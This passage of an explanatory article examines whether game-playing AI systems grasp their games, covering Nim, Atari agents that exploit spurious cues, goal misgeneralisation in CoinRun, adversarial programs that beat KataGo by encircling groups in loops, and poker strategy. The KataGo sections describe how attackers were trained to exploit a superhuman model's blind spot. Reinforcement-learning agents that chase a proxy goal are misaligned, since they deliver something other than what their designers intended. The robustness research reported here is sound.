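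*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) found a clearer gap between the two levels in Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, where the first player can win by leaving two equal arms and then copying the opponent, an ordinary AlphaZero-style program made every winning move in the sample games. On a 10-by-11 board it matched a perfect solver on only 47% of moves, and showing it earlier positions did not help.

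When the researchers added training on the solver's moves, the program played all 60 of its test games on that board without a mistake, which made it at least close to a champion. It was not an expert, however, because from random positions it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 cases.

The same gap appears in Connect Four, which is not an impartial game. The ordinary program matched a perfect solver on 79% of moves in full games but on only 59% of random positions. Strong Go programs also have blind spots in unusual positions, so parity cannot be the only reason self-play produces uneven skill.

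### What a player without the nim-sum can understand

Riis says in a 2026 statement from Queen Mary University of London, *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". The Nim results support this, but they give much less support to the stronger conclusion that a system that hasn't learned the principle does not understand the game.

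Zhou and Riis's program had the whole state as its input. The surrounding software ruled out illegal moves, and the search scored finished games by who had won. The networks failed to learn Bouton's rule, which is a distant consequence of the rules of the game. People who played Nim before 1901 did not know Bouton's rule either, but they knew what they were trying to do and that the other player was trying to stop them.

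Zhou and Riis contrast the networks with humans, who they think master Nim through a single abstract insight. They cite no evidence from human players, and most people who know the nim-sum have probably read about it or been told it. A fairer comparison would be with people who had only played the game. Many might never find the nim-sum, but they might discover simpler principles, such as that a player who has to move from two equal heaps will lose if the opponent copies every move. Testing the networks on equal heaps of sizes that were rare in training would show whether they had learned at least this principle.

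### Language models and the published rule

Language models, like people, can learn about Nim from text. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models on heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, in the version where whoever takes the last counter loses. The winning strategy is still to leave a nim-sum of zero, unless the move would leave only heaps of one, in which case the player should leave an odd number of them. The second player can always win from this start. Against a perfect opponent, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all 50 games in which they moved second. The smaller GPT-5 nano won 44.

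The researchers then disguised the game without changing its structure. In one version players dimmed light bulbs, and in another they added counters until the heaps reached fixed sizes. The three strongest models still chose a best move at least 99% of the time. In the version with added counters, GPT-5.4 mentioned Nim by name in only 76% of its reasoning summaries and GLM-5.2 in 71%. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling a known strategy. But a model can recognise a game without naming it, and the researchers did not report how well the models played when they didn't mention Nim.

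The models' results at tic-tac-toe suggest that the published formula for Nim matters. Against a perfect opponent, GPT-5.4 lost 4 of 100 tic-tac-toe games and GLM-5.2 lost 9, although neither made a mistake against one at ordinary Nim. Rada and Lisý think Nim is easier for these models because they can calculate the nim-sum, whereas tic-tac-toe requires them to keep track of threats on a board. Researchers would need to test a language model on an impartial game with no published solution to find out whether it could discover such a rule.

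## Pong and other Atari games: high scores from the wrong cues

The language models that played Nim could draw on published explanations of the game. An agent (any program that chooses actions) learns an Atari game from only the picture on the screen and the score. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari 2600 games this way, and later agents passed human scores on all the standard ones. Researchers then made small changes to the games and found that many agents had not learned what their scores suggested.

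### Learning from pixels and points

In the usual set-up, a neural network receives the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chooses a joystick action. Any points that follow count as reward. Training, known as reinforcement learning, adjusts the network to increase the return:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the same discount on later rewards as in MuZero's training, is often 0.99. DQN learns to estimate the return for each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO, another common method, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

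The network therefore receives the goal of the game only as reward. In Pong, where the goal is to hit the ball past the other paddle, the reward is a point won or lost some time after the actions that caused it. Training strengthens the network's response to anything on the screen that helps it choose good actions. If two things on the screen always move together, training on the score does not favor the one a person would watch.

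### Watching the other paddle

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The first to 21 points wins, and researchers report the difference in points, so scores run from −21 to 21.

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers.

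The team found this shortcut with a SCoBot, an agent whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

Agents that learn from pixels have no such tree. To find out what they rely on, researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the network's choice but don't show how the network uses them. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that watches the ball and aims past its opponent. But when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle and let the opponent keep playing, both the pixel-based agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random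 play, although the ball was as visible as before.

In another version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that this change lowered PPO's average score from 16.0 to −12.6. PPO agents trained on the changed game reached 18.1, so it was still easy to win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15.

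An agent can win at Pong without tracking the opponent's paddle. When the SCoBot team removed the paddle from the agent's list of objects, the agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was hidden. It won by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

The original SCoBot tracked its opponent's position closely, but only as a cue to where the ball was. Nothing in its decision tree represented the opponent as trying to win.

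The evidence for the pixel-based agents is less direct, because a missing or motionless paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could disrupt even a network that tracks the ball. A better test would be to move the opponent's paddle to arbitrary heights as the ball approaches and measure whether the agent's paddle follows the opponent's.

### Easier games, lower scores

HackAtari, the software behind the motionless opponent, now offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, two memory cells, 21 and 50, hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. To keep the opponent still, HackAtari restores the paddle's previous height whenever the ball is heading for the agent.

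Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions of their games. A lower score on a harder game proves little, since people would also do worse. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that leave human scores the same or raise them. If an agent does worse on such a version, added difficulty cannot explain the drop.

The researchers tested six types of pixel-based agent, along with several that received information about objects, on 32 variations of 17 games. Standard training lasted 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The agents could not learn during the tests.

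For comparison, the team recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. This part of the study covered 15 games, with one variation each.

The researchers measured each change in score relative to random play:

change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|,

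where M and R are the player's and the random player's scores in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the changed one. A change of −100% means that the player is no better than random. In Pong against the motionless opponent, PPO's change was about −85%, IMPALA's was about −10%, and people's was about +55%.

The table shows average scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
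|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
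| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games and did worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, and the others generally lost more.

IMPALA still outscored expert human players on average across the changed games. In Star Gunner, for instance, removing the mountains hardly affected its score, which was far above the experts' either way. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its more complex network and its training method may both have helped, but they did not test these explanations separately.

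SCoBots lost least, about 20% overall and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. However, people had helped by choosing which object properties and relations the SCoBots would receive.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The consent form told participants that the study was about unknown changes to games, and they could learn during their 15 minutes with the changed version. They also always played that version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They were not good players either, and PPO scored about as well in the changed Pong as they did in the original. But the argument only requires that the changes did not make the games harder for people, and for most games the results support this.

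A change that makes a game easier for a person may not make it easier for an agent that learns from points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but agents usually earn their points by punching monkeys at the bottom. Removing the monkeys takes away those points. In the 2024 HackAtari tests, even PPO agents trained on the version without monkeys scored zero, because they never came across the reward for climbing. These agents never learned to climb, which is a different failure from relying on a misleading cue, as in Pong.

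### Agents of 2026

Some newer agents cope much better with such changes. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with agents that receive each object's screen position. In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right calls for the same response wherever the player stands, but its screen coordinates differ each time, so the agent has to learn the response again for every location.

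Their remedy is to subtract the player's position p(player) from the position p of every object:

relative position = p − p(player).

They do the same with velocities. Their agent ORBiT feeds these numbers to a transformer. They trained ORBiT and four comparison agents on 13 ordinary Atari games, then tested them on HackAtari variations and on games where the whole picture had shifted slightly. Each test covered ten of the games.

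| What the agent receives | Loss on HackAtari | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 62% | 44% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 30% | 50% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 7% | 5% |
| Relative positions, transformer (ORBiT) | 4% | about 1% |

The results in the last column are expected for the agents with relative positions, because subtracting one position from another cancels any shift. The HackAtari results are more informative. They show how useful it is to describe a game this way, but the researchers supplied the relative positions, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would discover this description itself.

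The pixel-based agent's loss of only 7% on HackAtari is surprising, because it was a PPO agent, and in the 2025 study PPO lost more than half its score above random play in at least 12 of 15 games. The figures are not directly comparable, though. The two studies used different sets of games and different measures, and the newer average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The 7% therefore does not show that pixel-based agents have overcome the problem.

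Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found in *JAXtari* that agents still rely on the wrong cues. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules, graphics and rewards directly. PPO agents trained on the unmodified versions of 15 games did worse on most of the changed versions, including simplified ones.

### Bad eyesight, the wrong cue or the wrong goal

A low score on a changed game could mean that the agent no longer recognises what is on the screen, that it never learned how the objects relate to one another, or that it was pursuing something other than the intended goal. Changing the game in different ways helps to tell these explanations apart.

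Changing a game's colours tests an agent's vision, because the rules, movements and goal stay the same. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, PPO scored 391 in the original and 413 when all the bricks turned red. When the paddle and ball turned red instead, it scored 4. An agent that received only simple masks showing where the objects were went from 259 to 256. PPO's drop is therefore good evidence that its vision was fragile, but little evidence about whether it had learned how a paddle and ball interact. The same is true of the pixel-based agent that lost 88% when the picture shifted.

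The SCoBot is the clearest case of the Pong shortcut. It had the ball's exact position, but its decisions hardly depended on it, and it used the opponent's paddle instead. Because the agent was given the positions of objects, the fault must lie in what it learned to do with them rather than in its vision.

Agents that see the opponent do not always learn the shortcut. When the opponent stood still, IMPALA's score fell by only three points, and the score of a PPO agent that saw the objects without the background fell from 18 to 12. These agents must have relied on something other than the opponent's movement for most of their returns.

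None of these changes tests the goal directly, because the aim is still to win points. *JAXtari* allows such a test, for example by turning bonuses into penalties. Its developers caution that some changes also alter the best strategy, and recommend reporting changes to graphics, dynamics and rewards separately.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also remain skilful in a changed game while pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent learned a goal that matched the intended one in training, and it keeps pursuing that goal when the two no longer match.

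The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere in 2022, the trained agents went to the end of the level without collecting it. They could still get past obstacles, so they hadn't lost the ability to see the level or move through it. The reward was correct, but during training an agent would have earned the same reward whether it was aiming for the coin or for the end of the level.

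Kangaroo is different because the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. An agent earns the most points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, their SCoBots completed the level.

Delfosse and colleagues also describe the Pong shortcut as a misaligned goal, in which the agent aims to line up with the opponent's paddle. The agent could equally be trying to return the ball and using that paddle as a poor guide to where the ball is. In either case, it would score poorly when the opponent stands still. In CoinRun, it is much easier to tell which goal the agent has learned, because it skilfully makes its way to the end of the level.

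### Frostbite with a new goal

Brenden Lake and colleagues proposed a more demanding test of goals in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and has to get inside before freezing to death. Lake and colleagues pointed out that someone who has learned the game can immediately pursue a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or touching every floe exactly once.

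A person can switch goals because what they know about the game is separate from what they want to achieve in it. Knowing that the water is deadly helps a player whether they want to survive or die, so they only have to change their plan.

A policy trained on the score has no such separation. It turns frames directly into actions, and the reward is not one of its inputs. Like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, it stores only the results of pursuing one goal.

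DQN comes slightly closer, because it estimates the return for every action. A programmer could make it choose the action with the lowest estimate. This might work for dying quickly, since death ends the scoring. But each estimate assumes the agent will go back to playing for points on the next move, so the action with the lowest estimate may not lead to the lowest final score. The estimates would be even less useful for touching every floe once, because they do not record which floes the player has touched.

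Since nobody can tell such an agent about the new goal, a fairer test would give it the new reward and measure how much more training it needs. Researchers can also train a network that takes a goal as an extra input, but this works best for goals similar to those it was trained on.

Theory-based agents represent the goal separately from the outset. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described one, EMPA, in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA uses its experience of a game to infer a short program that specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two objects touch, and what counts as winning or losing. It plans by using this program to simulate what would happen next, and it seeks out objects whose effects it does not yet know. It generally learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did.

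Someone could give EMPA a new goal by replacing the winning condition in its program. What it had learned about ice and water would still hold, so it could make a new plan immediately. The tic-tac-toe search program adapts in the same way, except that EMPA works out the rules for itself. However, the experiments mainly measured how fast EMPA learned and did not test it on the full list of Frostbite goals.

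EMPA also starts with advantages that DQN lacks. It receives a description of the objects instead of pixels, and its designers gave it a vocabulary for the kinds of rules a game might have. It couldn't learn a goal that this vocabulary can't express, and it might not be able to learn the rules of some unfamiliar games, such as those that language models face in ARC-AGI-3.

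## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

Against normal opponents, KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human professional. But it loses to a program built to attack it, which a beginner can beat. These losses happen in ordinary Go, under rules KataGo trained on, whereas the Atari agents failed when researchers changed the game.

### Liberties, living groups and scoring

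In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. No move may recreate an earlier board position.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A living group usually encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group without two eyes can still survive by first capturing some of the stones around it.

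The game ends when both players pass. Each player scores a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Human players normally agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules in the experiments below don't include this step, so a player generally has to capture doomed stones before passing.

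David Wu created KataGo, which learns through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its network receives the whole board, the recent moves, the scoring rules in force and liberty counts computed by hand-written code. The network therefore has the state and the rules from the start, and has to learn what they imply.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then versions that searched more deeply.

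The first attacker exploited the scoring. It left stones that a human would consider doomed scattered through KataGo's territory, and waited for KataGo to pass without capturing them. KataGo without search lost 99.9% of these games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained the attacker again. This training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's had, and the new attacker found a way to win that did not depend on passing. The table shows its results against KataGo without the ban on passing. Visits are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

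| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. A search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but in five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

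A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. By move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. The attacker then made a small group that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded it with a loop of connected stones. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the loop from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

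The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about novice level on the online Go server KGS, and a novice on the research team beat it. Its success depends on a specific weakness in KataGo.

Other programs share the weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat. It had no further training and still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

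Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on KGS, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat virtually anyone. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

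### One stone that breaks the loop

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions to find out what the network was getting wrong. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop but didn't affect the groups' liberties, their chances of survival or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

The network has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the loop was intact, and earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on loops. Moving a stone did not produce the pattern when the loop was broken in both positions.

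So the network represents something about loops, even though it misjudges them. The researchers did not change these channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved, so the channels may only reflect a mistake that begins earlier. Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, could show whether the channels contribute to the mistake.

### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original attacker won about 6% of games against KataGo without search and none of 50 at 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

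*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. Each row of the table shows an attacker trained specifically against the version in that row.

| Version of KataGo or other defender | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
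| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

The 65% at 4,096 visits and the 56% at 65,536 come from different attackers and different versions of KataGo, so they do not show how much search helps. The second attacker was also stronger against the December version at high search, so the rise between the first two rows does not show that KataGo became easier to beat. Between those two results, Wu added positions from the first attacker's games to KataGo's training, which cut that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3% but did not stop the second attacker.

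Repeated rounds of attack and defence had the same problem. In each round, a copy of KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved copy. The final copy defended well against all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, by making a small loop around a compact group of its own stones. Another attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate copies, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

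The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between nearby points, while a transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. The transformer learned by playing against itself and won two of three games against professionals, but it still misjudged loops. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, where Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Changing one stone to break the loop reduced this to 1.7%.

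*ResTNet* (2024) combined the two types of network. Tseng and colleagues say it is more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to some loop positions.

They also found an attack that did not involve loops. KataGo's December 2023 version gave away two stones for no good reason, apparently overlooking that the ban on repeated positions would stop it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's input marks the moves that the ban currently forbids, so it had information about the rule but failed to foresee the rule's effect a few moves later. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, suggests that attacks like this one delay the damage until just beyond what the network can foresee. That fits the results, since the attacker's win rate fell steeply when KataGo searched more deeply.

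### KataGo in 2026

The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024. In 2026, the KataGo project released a stronger network based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. It may still misjudge loops, since KataGo also grew stronger between 2022 and 2024 and remained vulnerable.

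The failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer doesn't answer the question either, because that network trained without the special loop positions. KataGo's official networks have learned from a shared pool of games that includes them. Answering it would require training a new attacker against the 2026 network.

### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu's explanation, in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*, starts from how a convolutional network could judge whether a group is safe. Each stone could add its own liberties to the number its neighbours report and pass the total along the group. In symbols, the message from stone i to its neighbour j would be

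m(i → j) = l(i) + the sum of m(k → i) over i's other neighbours k,

where l(i) is the number of liberties credited to stone i. In a line of stones, the messages stop at the ends and the total is right. In a closed ring, they keep going round. Suppose a ring of 12 stones has four liberties. After 12 steps, a message travelling clockwise has counted all four, and after 24 steps it reports eight. The group would look much safer than it is.

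The experiments with single stones support this explanation, because breaking the loop corrects the evaluation without changing the real liberties. Wu also reports that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo badly misjudge loops in test positions.

But a literal miscount seems unlikely, because KataGo's input already includes liberty counts. The error may instead be in a broader estimate of a group's safety that the network builds up in a similar way. The transformer's failure also shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, although a transformer could have learned the same faulty method. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation that the fault comes from convolutional networks combined with a lack of examples, and did not know whether transformers would do better.

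### What the self-play games leave out

The lack of examples could explain why training never corrected the faulty method. Wu estimates that large loops not already safe occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A method that fails only on such loops would almost always work, and learning a better one would bring little reward.

KataGo improved after a small number of games began with loops, which is good evidence that missing examples were part of the problem. But if they were the whole problem, training on loops of several shapes should have protected it against others. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds supplied far more loops than ordinary self-play, yet small changes to the loop's size and position, or to the stones inside it, still defeated the network. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

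KataGo may need to train on a wider variety of loops, much as Othello-GPT did better when trained on random games than on championship ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce new attacks with less computing power, because training the attackers in their experiment took about 18 times as much as training the defenders. So far, though, the results also fit a network that learns individual kinds of loop and never a general method.

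### An opponent that thinks like KataGo

KataGo's search does include an opponent who tries to beat it, but this opponent has KataGo's own judgement. On the opponent's turn, the search follows the move c with the lowest value of

V(c) − α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimate of KataGo's prospects after c, and P(c) is the probability that KataGo's policy network gives to c. N is the number of positions examined so far from the current position, n(c) is the number examined after c, and α sets the weight of the second term. The search therefore concentrates on replies that KataGo itself would be likely to play, and evaluates them with KataGo's own value network. If that network wrongly rates a loop as safe, the search tends not to explore the opponent's attacks on it.

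Both sides also overlook the attack in self-play, so the mistake seldom leads to a loss in training. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not produce one.

The attacker's search, by contrast, models its particular opponent. On KataGo's turn, the search draws a move from KataGo's policy network. This model leaves out KataGo's own search, and the attacker sometimes lost games as a result. Wang and colleagues took five games that the attacker had been winning and then lost, went back to the decisive position in each, and let the attacker simulate KataGo's search as well. With enough simulation, the attacker found the right move in all five.

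KataGo's network also has an output that predicts the opponent's next move. KataGo uses this output only to speed up training, not to choose moves. In Steiner's terms, the output is not a representation for the program.

However, KataGo misjudges a loop in a fixed position whoever its opponent is, so its lack of a model of its attacker does not explain that error. A program can also be safe without such a model, as the tic-tac-toe table was.

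A model of the attacker might still help. It could direct KataGo's search towards the capture, and the value network would almost certainly register the loss once the stones were off the board. Researchers could test this by replacing KataGo's own policy with the attacker's in KataGo's search. If KataGo then saved its loops with the same value network and the same amount of search, the model of its opponent would have made up for its poor judgement of the position.

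### Losing the same way again

A person who lost two games because of a surrounded loop would probably watch for one in the third. KataGo's weights stay fixed during play, so it can lose the same way each time someone repeats the attack. By itself, this shows only that KataGo doesn't learn from the games it plays. A strong human player who forgot every game afterward might also keep falling into the same trap.

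KataGo's first defeat is more revealing, because a human opponent would have had no earlier defeat to learn from either. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. Against the loop attacks, it is usually enough to capture the attacker's stones inside the loop before the loop itself runs out of liberties. KataGo fails to do this even in the first game.

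Later versions of KataGo had trained on loops for months, yet they still lost to new variants that look much the same to people. This suggests that they had not learned what the variants have in common. But KataGo judges most other positions better than any person, so these losses do not support the game designer Frank Lantz's much broader conclusion that such programs cannot see the game.

The comparison is unequal in one respect, because the attackers could train for as long as they needed against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and nobody can do that to a person. An unchanging copy of a human champion might have weaknesses that nobody has found. But to match KataGo's, they would have to let a player of beginner's strength win nearly every game.

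Avoiding the trap doesn't prove understanding either. At one stage of the attacker's training, an early version of KataGo resisted the attacker better than stronger versions did. Wang and colleagues think this was because the early version often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save the group under attack.

Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The updated program might soon stop losing in exactly the same way, but a better test of whether it had understood its mistake would be to let it lose one loop and then attack another of a different size elsewhere on the board.

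## Poker: beliefs about an opponent, and play that needs none

KataGo's self-play produced a strategy that some opponents can exploit. For very small poker games, people can calculate exactly a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and that strategy contains no information about any opponent.

### Kuhn poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means declining to bet. After a check, the second player may check or bet. A player facing a bet can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

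Betting with a jack is a bluff, because it can win only if the other player folds. A player who never bluffs reveals a strong card with every bet, and one who bluffs too often will be called. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the equilibrium strategies for this game. The second player has only one. The first player has many, and the table shows the simplest, which always begins with a check.

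| Card | First player, after checking | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Folds to a bet | Bets ⅓ of the time after a check, folds to a bet |
| Queen | Calls a bet ⅓ of the time | Checks after a check, calls a bet ⅓ of the time |
| King | Calls a bet | Bets after a check, calls a bet |

The bluffing rate of ⅓ leaves a first player who holds the queen with nothing to gain by calling more or less often. Before the bet, the second player was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. But the second player bets with every king and only a third of jacks, so

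P(jack | bet) = ⅓ / (⅓ + 1) = ¼.

Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. Similarly, the first player's calling rate means the second player gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

There are six equally likely deals: jack against queen, jack against king, queen against jack, queen against king, king against jack, and king against queen. The first player's average result, taking them in that order, is

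(−1 − 1 + ⅔ − 4/3 + 4/3 + 1) / 6 = −1/18 of a chip per hand.

This loss comes from acting first. Players normally take turns in the two seats, so someone who follows the table will at least break even in the long run against any opponent.

### An opponent who never bluffs

If the second player follows the table except that they never bet with a jack, a first player who follows the table still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, gaining nothing from the second player's mistake.

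A first player who knows about the mistake can fold the queen to every bet, since a bet now always means a king. That raises the average result to zero. The player can also bet with every king, since checking no longer tempts the opponent to bluff. With both changes the average is +1/18 of a chip per hand, the best possible against this opponent. Adapting gains 1/9 of a chip per hand, and it requires a model of the opponent, even if the model contains only the fact that this player never bluffs.

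The right adaptation depends on exactly how the opponent plays. Murgoci and colleagues describe a scripted player called the Nit, who never bluffs and also folds the queen to every bet. Against the Nit, the first player should bluff with every jack, which raises the average to +1/6. Bluffing gains nothing against the previous opponent, who sometimes calls with a queen.

Adapting also carries the risk of becoming predictable. If the first player folds every queen and bets only with kings, an opponent who notices can fold to every bet and bet after every check. The first player would then lose ⅓ of a chip per hand, six times as much as with the table. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) limits this risk by giving a program a fixed budget for departing from its baseline strategy. In Leduc poker, a six-card game, the program gained nearly six times as much against weak opponents as it lost against the opponent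 that suited it least.

A network can learn to adapt in this way. Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, a program that reads a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent. They trained it against copies of itself and a set of scripted players, then tested it with the record visible and with it hidden. The figures are average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of stakes in poker.

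| Game and opponents | Record visible | Record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, scripted players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new scripted players | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Leduc, scripted players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new scripted players | 1.16 | 0.52 |

The two columns differed only in the record, so the network must have been using information about the particular opponent. The results for new players in Leduc also suggest that it had not simply learned to recognise its training opponents. But almost all the scripted players had fixed habits, so the network needed to represent only how they tended to bet, not what they wanted or believed.

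### What DeepStack keeps track of

The best-known poker programs of 2017 to 2019 were DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus. They played Texas hold'em, in which players combine private cards with shared ones, and they aimed for equilibrium play. According to Murgoci and colleagues, programs of this kind play each hand without using what happened in earlier ones.

Such programs reason with ranges. A range gives a probability for each hand that a player might hold, given the betting so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each action:

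new P(hand) ∝ old P(hand) × P(action | hand).

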